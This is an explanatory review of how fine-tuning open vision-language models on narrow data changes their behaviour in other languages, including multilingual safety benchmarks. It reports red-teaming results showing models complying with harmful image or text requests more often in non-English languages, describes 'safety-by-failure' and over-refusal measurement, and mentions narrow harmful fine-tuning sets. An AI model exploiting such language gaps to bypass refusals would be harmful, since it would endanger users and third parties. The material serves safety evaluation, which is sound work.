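# How fine-tuning open vision-language models on narrow data affects their behaviour in other languages, and how to measure the change

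## What does fine-tuning a vision-language model on narrow data involve?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Several companies and research groups publish the weights of such models, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further on their own examples. This further training, called fine-tuning, often uses narrow data, meaning examples confined to a single task, subject or language.

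A team at an online marketplace might fine-tune an open model on a few thousand English questions about product photos, such as what colour a jacket is or whether a charger has a European plug, and then use it to answer customers who write in Swahili. Swahili is an untrained language here, meaning that it is absent from the fine-tuning data, though it may have been included in pretraining, the earlier and much larger phase of training on general text. The Swahili answers may improve because the model has been trained on product photos. The model may also start answering Swahili questions in English, or comply with a harmful Swahili request that it used to refuse. The team could not detect any of these changes with its English test questions.

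### The parts of the model, and which of them training changes

Most open vision-language models follow the design that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes for a model named LLaVA, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A projector, a single matrix in LLaVA, converts those features into vectors of the same size as those that represent words. The language backbone, a pretrained language model, takes these vectors and the question as input and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

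The backbone is by far the largest part. The smallest version of LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor to LLaVA, has 303.5 million parameters in the vision encoder, 21 million in the projector and 6.74 billion in the backbone, or about 95% of the total, according to its release page (LLaVA, 2024). In *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the same three parts have 1.9 billion, 0.08 billion and 7.7 billion parameters, so the backbone's share is about 80%.

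Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language backbone on 158,000 examples of images with instructions and answers, keeping the vision encoder frozen. This second stage, called visual instruction tuning, turns a language backbone into a usable vision-language model. Bai and colleagues also froze the vision encoder and trained the rest of the model in their last stage, whereas the LLaVA-NeXT developers trained the full model.

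A team that starts from a finished model must again choose which parts to train. *LLaRA*, a 2024 robot-control project, updated the projector and backbone of a finished LLaVA. Dima, Smădu and Cercel (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision–Language Models*, froze all the vision weights and trained small additions to the backbone. Their survey of specialised models also includes some, for geometry and for medical images, whose developers trained every part. All these projects change the backbone, which holds most of a model's ability in Swahili. Training on photos with English captions can therefore change how the model handles a Swahili question that comes without a photo.

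### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. For each example, the model assigns a probability to every token of the desired answer, given the image, the question and the answer tokens that came before. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the whole answer as the product of these:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × … × p(x_L | image, question, x₁ … x_{L−1})

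Here x₁ to x_L are the tokens of the answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so each token adds a term. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, and one that it gave 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the sum. In LLaVA, only the answer tokens and the marker that ends the answer count towards the loss. The model reads the question but is not trained to reproduce it.

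The formula has no term for anything outside the data, so an adjustment that makes the marketplace's English answers more likely lowers the loss even if it damages Swahili grammar. It can also weaken refusals, unless the team has included examples of them. Since every answer in the data is in English, each training step makes English tokens more likely after an image. Visual instruction tuning uses the same objective, mostly on English data. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses the term "multilingual erosion" for the resulting tendency to fall back on English.

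### LoRA

Few teams retrain all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter backbone. The usual economy is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices beside them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), each adapted weight matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user sets the rank r, which is small, and α, which scales the update. *AILoRA* (2025) explains that B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

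Training A and B instead of W₀ cuts the number of trained parameters from d × k to r × (d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 parameters instead of 16,777,216, or 0.78% as many. Dima and colleagues set both r and α to 16 and adapted every linear layer of the backbone. They trained 41 million parameters for a version of LLaVA-NeXT (0.60% of the model) and 40 million for Qwen2-VL (0.58%). Their largest run, on an 11-billion-parameter model, took 4 hours and 40 minutes on one graphics processor, which is within reach of a small company.

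Training so few parameters may partly protect other languages. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. However, the update BA acts on everything that passes through the layer, including Swahili, and training only 0.6% of the parameters does not limit the change in behaviour to 0.6%. LoRA makes that change easier to measure because W₀ stays fixed, so switching off the added matrices restores the original model.

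### Three ways for data to be narrow

Data can be narrow in its task, its language or the kind of harmful content it contains. The marketplace's examples are narrow in task because they are all questions about products, and none requires a summary, a translation or a refusal. Data is narrow in language when, for example, a team translates a general instruction set into Romanian and trains on that alone. It is narrow in harmful content when the example answers comply with one kind of harmful request, such as requests for scam messages. Researchers build such harmful sets on purpose to see how widely training on them damages a model's behaviour. An attacker could also build one, and a careless team might collect one without noticing.

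Real data sets are often narrow in more than one way. The published study most similar to the marketplace case is *Towards Cross-Lingual Explanation of Artwork in Large-scale Vision Language Models* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024). It used LoRA to train LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL on English explanations of artworks from Wikipedia, with prompts that asked for, say, the history of the Mona Lisa, and then tested the models in ten languages. The training data were narrow in both task and language. So were those of Dima and colleagues, who trained on about 25,000 Romanian question-answer pairs about everyday photos.

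The overlap makes results harder to interpret. If the marketplace's model gets worse in Swahili, the cause might be training on English or training on product questions, and only control models trained on other data can separate the two. Training on narrow data also teaches a model a particular style. Ozaki and colleagues found that the artwork training cut the average length of LLaVA-NeXT's English explanations from 252 to 83 but raised Qwen-VL's from 155 to 177. Such changes in style can affect an automatic score even when the model has lost no knowledge.

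### The models and their languages

Much of the fine-tuning research uses LLaVA-NeXT and the early Qwen models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Their developers built them for very few languages. The Chinese company Alibaba pretrained Qwen-VL on 1.4 billion image-text pairs, 77.3% in English and 22.7% in Chinese.

LLaVA-NeXT was trained on image data only in English, yet it could answer questions about images in Chinese. The benchmark scores on its release page suggest that this ability came from its backbone language model. The versions built on Vicuna scored 6.8 points lower in Chinese than in English at 7 billion parameters and 5.6 points lower at 13 billion. The 34-billion version, built on a different backbone, scored 79.3 in English and 79.0 in Chinese. Its larger size may explain some of the improvement, but going from 7 to 13 billion parameters narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points,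 so the change of backbone probably accounts for most of the difference.

Later Qwen models cover more languages. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) added support for reading text in images in most European languages, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Vietnamese and some others. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training data for reading text in 39 languages besides English and Chinese, although the image captions used in pretraining were still mostly in those two. Alibaba says Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, covers 201 languages and dialects, compared with 119 for the Qwen3 series. The newest open release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, takes images as well as text, and its weights came out in early December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

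These counts measure different things. A backbone may handle Swahili text well even if the vision side cannot read a Swahili label in a photo, and developers who list a language as supported don't promise equal quality in it. The stage of training at which a language was added also matters. Malik and colleagues distinguish models such as PALO and Parrot, whose developers added languages only during instruction tuning, from Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data throughout training. A result from LLaVA-NeXT or PALO is therefore weak evidence about a current Qwen model, and teams that fine-tune today will mostly start from current models.

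### Why "low-resource" has no single definition

Most studies would count Swahili as a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or image-text data available for training. But studies apply the term to very different languages. Dima and colleagues use it for Romanian, and their survey table of models for low-resource languages includes Italian, Korean and Vietnamese ones. Ozaki and colleagues, by contrast, chose Italian as a test language because it is among the languages with the most Wikipedia articles. *Chitrarth* (2025), which presents a model for ten Indian languages, uses the term for Indic languages, some of which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. Alibaba's examples are Hawaiian, Fijian and the Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili.

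Part of the disagreement is about which resource is scarce. Romanian has plenty of web text, but Dima and colleagues found that it lacked large collections of images with Romanian text and models tuned for Romanian tasks. For Fijian, ordinary text is scarce too. A finding about "low-resource languages" based on Italian and Korean is of little use to the marketplace team for Swahili, so it is safer to compare studies by the languages they tested than by that label.

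### What may shift, and how to express the change

Fine-tuning can move several outcomes at once, and not always in the same direction.

| Outcome | What it measures | In the marketplace case |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly | The model names the right colour when the question is in Swahili |
| Language fidelity | Whether the answer is in the language of the question | A Swahili question gets a Swahili answer |
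| Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal rate: share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines. Unsafe-answer rate: share that get an answer judged unsafe | A customer asks in Swahili how to turn a pictured product into a weapon |
| Over-refusal | Refusal of harmless requests | The model declines to describe a kitchen knife |
| Stability under altered inputs | Whether answers hold up when the image or wording changes in a way that should not matter | The same jacket, photographed slightly blurred, keeps its colour |

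Harmful requests need both a refusal rate and an unsafe-answer rate, because some replies are neither refusals nor unsafe answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 100 harmful requests in Swahili, refuses 30, answers 30 unsafely, and gives confused or irrelevant replies to the other 40. After fine-tuning, it refuses 15, answers 15 unsafely and is confused by 70. The unsafe-answer rate has halved because the model understands fewer of the requests. Malik and colleagues call a low unsafe-answer rate with this cause "safety-by-failure". Many papers report only the unsafe-answer rate, often under the name "attack success rate", so readers can't tell whether a low rate comes from refusals or from confusion.

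For any of these outcomes, two quantities describe what fine-tuning did:

- Change in one language = score after fine-tuning − score before, on the same prompts in that language.
- Change relative to English = change in that language − change in English, on the same prompts in translation.

If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 80% in English and from 60% to 35% in Swahili, the changes are −10 and −25 points, and the Swahili change relative to English is −15 points. Swahili-speaking customers experience the full 25-point drop. The 15-point difference is the part specific to Swahili, although it takes statistical tests to tell a real difference from chance.

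Starting levels can distort the second quantity. If the refusal rate in Swahili starts at 8%, it can fall by at most 8 points. A 10-point drop in English would then make Swahili look better protected, even if the model stopped refusing in Swahili altogether.

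## How safe and capable are open models across languages before further fine-tuning?

Open vision-language models comply with many harmful requests even before further fine-tuning, and the rate depends partly on the language. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), Shi, Shao and colleagues tested 11 open models, each with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. GPT-5 labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and its labels mostly matched those of human checkers. Averaged over the models, the unsafe-answer rate ranged from 37.5% in English to 44.0% in Finnish. The models refused only 2% to 3% of harmless requests.

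The rate of unsafe answers differed far more between models than between the ten languages. Llama-3.2-Vision gave unsafe answers to about 23% of the requests and MiniCPM-V-4.5 to about 56%.

### Harm in the picture and harm in the text

Shi and colleagues divided the pairs into two sets of nearly equal size. In the image-dominant set, the picture contains the harmful content and the question sounds innocent. For example, a picture of the words "drug extraction" might come with a question about what kind of experiment it shows. In the text-dominant set, the harmful content is in the question. For example, a user shows a photo of a tidy office desk and asks how the file layout could help to create fake documents. The researchers translated the questions in both sets and, in the image-dominant set, also redrew any words in the pictures in each language.

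The gap between languages ran in opposite directions in the two sets:

| Where the harm lies | Unsafe answers in English and Chinese | Unsafe answers in the other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 34.39% | 31.72% |
| In the text | 44.14% | 47.94% |

Their explanation is that a model has to read a picture before it can act on the harm in it, and that models read pictures better in English and Chinese. Results by type of picture fit this account. The unsafe-answer rate was 21% for pictures without words, 35% for pictures of words alone and 40% for pictures that combined the two. A harmful question in plain text is easier to understand, so the model's safety depends more on whether it has learned to refuse in the language of the question. All this is plausible but untested, because the study did not record how often the models refused or misunderstood the harmful requests.

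Some models also went against the averages. When the harmful content was in the text, Gemma-3 was less safe in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages (36.4% against 29.2%). When it was in the picture, Qwen3-VL was less safe in the other eight (29.8% against 26.4%). Sampling error is small because there were many prompts, and a second judge model found both average gaps in the same direction. But the averages cover only seven model series, so they are a weak guide to how a new model will behave.

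Even a harmless picture can affect safety. Shi and colleagues repeated the text-dominant test without pictures on three of the models, and the unsafe-answer rate fell from 43.8% to 19.1% in English and Chinese and from 47.9% to 28.2% in the other languages. Some of the questions refer to the picture and may make little sense without it, which could explain part of the drop. But adding a picture of random noise raised the rates again, to 34.4% and 36.3%. A text-only safety test can therefore understate how often a model complies with harmful requests when a customer attaches a photo.

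### What the benchmark can tell about low-resource languages

Shi and colleagues count only English and Chinese as high-resource, though most of their other eight languages (Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish) have plenty of text online. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) uses a scale that puts Arabic, German and Japanese in the top tier with English. It also reports how much text each language has in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages. Russian has 6,400 gigabytes, German and Japanese about 1,650 each, and Azerbaijani 29.

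Grouping the eight languages also hides large differences between them. When the harmful content was in the text, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 60.5% of requests in English, 58.7% in Russian and 77.2% in Finnish. Norwegian had one of the lowest rates of unsafe answers when averaged across all the models, but the researchers suspect this is because the models followed Norwegian instructions poorly. They also warn that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely few resources.

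### The widening gap in newer Qwen models

The three generations of Qwen models in the benchmark show how the starting point has moved. These are the unsafe-answer rates when the text carried the harm:

| Model series | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 |

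Both groups of languages became much safer, but the gap between them widened because the rate fell by 44 points in English and Chinese and by only 35 points in the others. Each row averages models of two or three sizes, and the mix differs between rows, so the exact figures are less comparable. Larger models do not seem to close the gap. In a separate test of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, Shi and colleagues found rates of 14.3% and 34.7%, a gap of 20 points.

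A team that fine-tunes Qwen3-VL thus starts with a model that is less safe outside English and Chinese. If the team tests the model only after training, it could easily blame its own data for a safety gap that was already in Alibaba's release.

### Refusing, complying and failing to understand

Malik and colleagues measured refusal rates as well as unsafe-answer rates, to tell refusals from confusion. They translated the 1,680 harmful questions of MM-SafetyBench, an English benchmark, into 11 other languages, including Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and put the questions to PALO, PARROT and Qwen3-VL. In one condition, the harmful question came as text with a plain black image, so that differences between languages would mostly reflect how well the backbone understood each language.

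PALO gave the fewest unsafe answers in the languages it handled worst. Its rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, while PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of the questions in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. The low rates don't show that PALO was safer in Bengali and Urdu, because it rarely refused in either language. It often described things that were not in the picture, repeated filler phrases or wrote about something else, and the researchers had told their judge model to mark gibberish as safe.

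They therefore distinguish three outcomes of a harmful request:

- Refusal: the model understands the request and declines it.
- Compliance: the model understands the request and gives a harmful answer.
- Failure to understand: the model misses the request and produces something irrelevant, which the judge counts as safe.

The third outcome produces safety-by-failure. The Multimodal Safety Test Suite, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2025, already included a related category, "safe by accident".

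In a second condition, the harmful words appeared in the picture and the text contained only a harmless question. PALO gave unsafe answers to up to 35% of these requests when the words in the picture were in English, but to only 0% to 4% when they were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, where refusals were also close to zero. Malik and colleagues then asked the question in English and left the words in the picture in the other language. The unsafe-answer rate rose in several languages, because making part of the input easier to understand exposed harmful behaviour the model already had.

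Fine-tuning could do the same. If product training improved PALO's Urdu, the model might give unsafe answers in Urdu at a higher rate even if its refusals had not weakened, because it hardly refused in Urdu to begin with. Measuring the three outcomes separately before and after training shows whether the rate rose because refusals weakened or because the model's Urdu improved.

### How well Qwen3-VL understands what it refuses

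Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern to PALO. When the question came as text, it gave unsafe answers least often in English (3%) and most often in Bengali (16%), with Hindi at 13%. Malik and colleagues conclude that the model understands requests across languages and that its remaining unsafe answers reveal real gaps in safety training. The Bengali figure does show that the model understood a fair number of harmful requests well enough to comply.

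The evidence that Qwen3-VL refuses the rest is weaker. When the words were in the picture, it refused between 4% and 21% of requests, depending on the languages, and gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 16%. At least 63% of its replies were neither. Some of these may have been sensible, harmless answers and others misunderstandings, but the published rates do not separate the two.

Human ratings of Japanese answers suggest that many such replies are of little use. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) used requests that are harmful only when combined with a picture, such as a photo of banknotes sent with a message saying the user is going to print a million of them. They rated 80 answers per model in each language and separated useful safe answers from safe but useless ones.

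| Model and language | Unsafe | Safe but useless | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, English | 3.8% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, Japanese | 10.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| InternVL3, English | 11.2% | 17.6% | 71.2% |
| InternVL3, Japanese | 23.8% | 47.4% | 28.8% |

Only one of the researchers rated the English answers, while at least two native speakers rated the Japanese ones, so the comparison is preliminary. Still, the difference in raters is unlikely to explain all of the 49-point drop in useful answers. The drop occurred in Japanese, which is far from a low-resource language, and in the model that Malik and colleagues present as the counterexample to safety-by-failure.

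Poor Japanese may be one cause, but combining the picture with the question was also part of the difficulty, since the open models often gave better answers to Japanese requests that named the object in words instead of showing it. Some answers were unsafe even though the model had misunderstood the picture, so a measurement that treats every misunderstanding as safe would miss them. Noe and colleagues examined 38 answers, from all five models in their study, in which the model had clearly misidentified the picture. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, 4 were safe and useful, and 9 were unsafe, for example because the model recommended a dangerous action other than the one the user had asked about.

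### Is shallow multilingual tuning the cause?

Only Qwen3-VL kept refusing across languages, so Malik and colleagues attribute safety-by-failure to the late addition of languages in PALO and PARROT, which they call shallow multilingual adaptation. If they are right, this matters for fine-tuning, because a team that trains a finished model on translated examples is also adding a language late.

The comparison cannot establish this, because the three models differ in much else:

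| Model | Language backbone | Vision encoder | Multilingual training with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALO | LLaMA-2-7B, pretrained mostly on English | CLIP | Instruction tuning in 10 languages |
| PARROT | Qwen-1.5-7B, strongest in English and Chinese | CLIP | Instruction tuning in 6 languages |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3, strongly multilingual | SigLIP 2 | Several stages of training |

Qwen3-VL is also newer and had different safety training. Any of these differences could explain its refusals. PALO had trouble with Urdu even when the harmful question was plain text and the image was black, so its mostly English backbone is an obvious possible cause. To isolate the effect of late tuning, researchers would have to keep the backbone and encoder the same and vary only the stage at which the languages were added. Malik and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether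 a given failure began in the vision encoder, the projector or the backbone.

Evidence from text-only models shows that safety-by-failure can arise without visual instruction tuning. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six text models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares many words with English. Native speakers judged a sample of 120 replies per model and language, scoring harm and comprehension separately, which most safety studies do not do.

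| Model and language | Refused | Unsafe | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B, Nigerian Pidgin | 27% | 28% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B, Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 38% | 16% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Nigerian Pidgin | 36% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Yoruba | 0% | 31% | 31% |

Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family of language models as Qwen3-VL's backbone, had an unsafe-answer rate of 1% in Yoruba because it understood almost nothing. In Pidgin, which it understood fairly well, the rate was twice as high as in English. So in a rare enough language, even a model from a strongly multilingual family can seem safe only because it doesn't understand. Late tuning may well make this problem worse, but the problem can occur without it. Qwen3-VL might get results much like PALO's if someone tested it in Yoruba.

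Poor comprehension does not always keep the unsafe-answer rate low. Llama-3.3-70B understood fewer than a third of the Yoruba requests, but it gave unsafe answers almost twice as often as in English because it refused none of them. Some models did much better, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not open. It understood 92% of the Yoruba requests, refused 55% and gave unsafe answers to 6%. The comprehension scores need some caution, because GPT-4o mini scored only 50% in English, where it refused 47% of the requests, and the raters may have counted some of those refusals as failures to understand.

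Other work looks inside text models to find out why they fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers Swahili, Twi, Hausa and Amharic. For most combinations of language and model, harmful requests produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produce in English. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests without connecting it to refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) likewise argues that a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in Swahili may therefore still have understood it, and improving the model's Swahili alone might not make it refuse.

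### Accuracy when the language changes

Models also do worse on harmless tasks outside English, though the gap is smaller for newer models. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tests whether a model can link objects to attributes when the language changes partway through. In its benchmark, M2BIND, a picture might show a cyan cube and a yellow cone. A text in one language assigns an item to each colour, and a question in the same or another language asks which item the cone contains. To answer, the model must find the cone's colour in the picture and then look up that colour in the text.

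A recent LLaVA model chose the right item 99.5% of the time when both text and question were in English, and 90% of the time when the text was in Mandarin and the question in Arabic. Its confidence dropped more sharply. The margin, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the right item and the wrong one, fell from 5.45 to 2.80. These margins correspond to odds of roughly 230 to 1 and 16 to 1. A model can thus lose much of its lead for the right answer before its accuracy falls much, and further training could then make its accuracy drop sharply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy stayed at 95% or above, and its margin was higher for an English text with an Arabic question than when both were in English.

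Malik and colleagues found that images altered to make PALO or PARROT fail in one language generally made them fail in others too.

Manea and colleagues tested whether models notice finer details, using 953 pairs of photos with captions in 14 languages. The photos in each pair differ in one object, as do their captions. For example, one photo shows an elephant behind a fence and the other shows a giraffe. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches photos and captions correctly in all eight arrangements, which guessing would achieve about 0.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% in English and 50.4% in Azerbaijani, the tested language with the least web text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.4% in English and 33.5% in Azerbaijani, and Aya Vision, a model built for multilingual use, scored 49.6% and 12.5%. Across the models tested, the amount of web text in a language predicted accuracy better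 than the language's similarity to English did.

Most of the models also favoured English captions, tending to pick a wrong caption in English over a correct one in another language. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference, and Qwen3-VL had almost none. The English instructions might have encouraged this, but French instructions produced a similar pattern.

In the Qwen series, the safety gap between languages widened while the accuracy gap narrowed. Manea and colleagues' test and Lingua-SafetyBench share four languages besides English: Arabic, German, Japanese and Russian. On average, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 7.0 points less accurate in these four than in English, and Qwen3-VL-8B was 3.3 points less accurate. Between the same two generations, the gap in unsafe answers to harmful text grew from 7.0 to 11.9 points. The comparison is rough because the language groups and model sizes do not match exactly,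 but it suggests that a model can catch up in understanding a language without catching up in refusing harmful requests in it.

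## Why do models tuned on English images and text answer in English?

Visual instruction tuning, which turns a language backbone into a vision-language model, is itself fine-tuning on narrow data, because most of its examples are in English. It is far larger than any fine-tuning the marketplace team would run. LLaVA 1.5, from 2023, was trained on about 1.2 million examples, more than 99% of them in English. The effect of this training on other languages is the earliest evidence of how tuning on English photo questions can change a model's answers in Swahili.

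### The effect of adding an image

In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) found that a LLaVA-style model is more likely to answer a non-English question in English when the question comes with an image. They called this image-induced fidelity loss.

The researchers took 7,740 questions in 14 languages from three benchmarks and asked the model each one twice, once with the image and once with a written description instead, so the content stayed roughly the same. They used GlotLID, a language-identification tool, to determine the language of each answer, and labelled 1,000 answers by hand to correct for its errors. The loss is the share of answers in the right language with the description minus the share with the image.

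Hinck and colleagues report that the loss was 6 to 14 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, 11 to 19 points for the 13-billion version and 43 to 53 points for LLaVA-Gemma-2B, depending on the benchmark. A fourth model, BakLLaVA, showed no clear loss on one of the benchmarks.

The losses also varied by language. These are the losses in points for seven languages on the largest benchmark, which has 525 translated questions per language. They appear not to be corrected for GlotLID's errors.

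| Language | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.4 | 5.7 | 79.3 |
| Japanese | 2.1 | 5.6 | 52.6 |
| Chinese | 2.6 | 7.1 | 67.2 |
| German | 5.4 | 10.5 | 68.8 |
| Arabic | 3.8 | 17.4 | 71.8 |
| Bengali | 8.4 | 24.4 | 48.3 |
| Thai | 4.5 | 25.8 | 53.8 |

Bengali and Thai lost several times as much as Spanish in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in LLaVA-Gemma-2B Spanish lost the most and Bengali the least. Different starting levels could explain the reversal, since if a model seldom answers in Bengali even without an image, its rate of Bengali answers can't fall much further. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to which language is worst served.

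### Which component is responsible

The preference for English could come from the backbone, the vision encoder or the training data. LLaVA 1.5's backbone, Vicuna, learned mainly from English text, and its vision encoder, CLIP, learned from English captions. To separate these causes, Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of LLaVA with the same recipe but different components, and estimated the effect of each change on Chinese and German questions:

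| Change | Chinese, in points | German, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna replaced by a backbone with much more Chinese or German text | +17 | +7 |
| CLIP replaced by DINOv2, an encoder trained without text | −20 | −11 |
| English training data replaced by a machine translation | −16 | −37 |

A positive number means more answers in the right language when the question came with an image. Only changing the backbone helped, and the researchers conclude that the problem lies mainly there.

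The regression behind these estimates weakens that conclusion because, as printed, it has no term for how each change affects answers to questions without an image. It therefore can't distinguish a backbone that answers in Chinese more often in every situation from one whose choice of language is less affected by images.

The result for translated data is also odd, because training on German answers should make German answers more likely. Hinck and colleagues suggest that poor translations may have caused it, although their automatic checks found no sign of copied English or unusual repetition. This one result is a weak reason to avoid translated training data.

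In the models studied, the vectors that the projector produces from images formed a cluster separate from the vectors for text in any language. This suggests that the projector does not turn images into something close to English words, and that the backbone determines the language of the answer.

To test this, they tried to steer the backbone towards the right language:

1. They ran the sentence "Describe this image in detail." through the backbone in English and in the target language, and recorded the output of a layer about a third of the way through.
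2. They subtracted the English output from the other one, which gave a vector for the target language.
3. They added this vector to the same layer's output for every token of the answer.

The method needs no training, but it requires knowing which language the answer should be in. It reduced the average loss from 8.5 to 3.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, from 17.5 to 10.3 in the 13-billion version and from 68.1 to 51.3 in LLaVA-Gemma-2B. The models could evidently still write in these languages, at least some of the time. It is less clear where the preference for English arose, because pushing a backbone towards Arabic would probably produce more Arabic whatever had caused the English answers.

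A small drop can mislead if the model already often answered in the wrong language. On the largest benchmark, adding an image lowered the share of Arabic questions that BakLLaVA answered in Arabic by only 1 percentage point. But with steering, that share was 61 points higher than with a written description and no steering. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 39% with the description alone, before any image was added.

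### Multilingual backbones and later models

The models described so far date from 2023 and early 2024, and most have backbones trained mainly on English. Switching to a multilingual backbone does not necessarily fix the problem. Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, built a model on Salamandra, a 7-billion-parameter backbone trained on 35 European languages, and gave it several million English visual examples. When asked in another language for a short caption, the model mostly answered in English. Only 2.7% of its answers to German prompts were in German. French had the highest rate among the non-English languages, at 12.2%.

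A multilingual backbone thus does not stop a model from answering in English if its visual training is long and entirely in English. Salamandra's visual training was much longer than LLaVA 1.5's, which may be why it did worse than the bilingual backbones in the earlier study. Pikabea and colleagues did not test the same prompts without images, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the problem depends on the image.

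Current open models are unlikely to behave this badly. Qwen3-VL, for example, was trained on multilingual data throughout. But neither study measured language fidelity in Qwen3-VL or anything newer, so a team should check its own starting model. The Salamandra result is still a warning, because training on images with English-only text suppressed languages the backbone could already handle. Fine-tuning with LoRA on a few thousand examples would change a model much less than full training on millions did here, but these studies do not show how much less.

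### What the backbone forgets

A model that answers a Swahili question in English may only prefer English, or it may have lost some of its Swahili. Training on a new task can damage earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, compared two backbones on text benchmarks before and after visual instruction tuning. These are five of the seven benchmarks, with accuracy in percent:

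| Benchmark | Llama 3, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 75.6 → 55.2 | 40.0 → 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 52.0 → 42.8 | 52.2 → 48.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.2 → 74.8 | 78.0 → 76.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.0 → 73.0 | 66.4 → 73.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.8 → 79.2 | 81.4 → 81.2 |

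*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) found much less forgetting in some models. The researchers trained nine backbones with the LLaVA 1.5 recipe and tested them on five text benchmarks. Vicuna, already fine-tuned to follow written instructions, gained 0.4 points overall. The plain version of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model lost 2.2 points, while the instruction-tuned version gained 1.2. The researchers argue that instruction tuning protects a backbone because it resembles the visual training that follows.

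Their results only partly support this. LLaMA 2, the base model for Vicuna, gained 1.8 points, more than Vicuna did. The Llama 3 backbone that lost 20 points on GSM8K was probably instruction-tuned as well, judging by its high starting score.

The choice of benchmarks explains more of the disagreement. Srivastava and colleagues did not use the maths benchmark GSM8K, where Yu and Ananiadou found the largest loss. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the LLaVA models built on Vicuna did worse than Vicuna on GSM8K, but about as well or better on most of the other seven text tasks. Two studies of the same backbone can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one tests maths.

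The backbone matters too. Ratzlaff and colleagues compared two LLaVA models that differed only in their backbone, Vicuna or Mistral, and the Mistral version got worse on every task except CommonsenseQA. Mistral was initially the stronger backbone, so they suggest that stronger backbones have more to lose. Llama 3's large drop on GSM8K fits this idea, but three backbones are too few to establish it.

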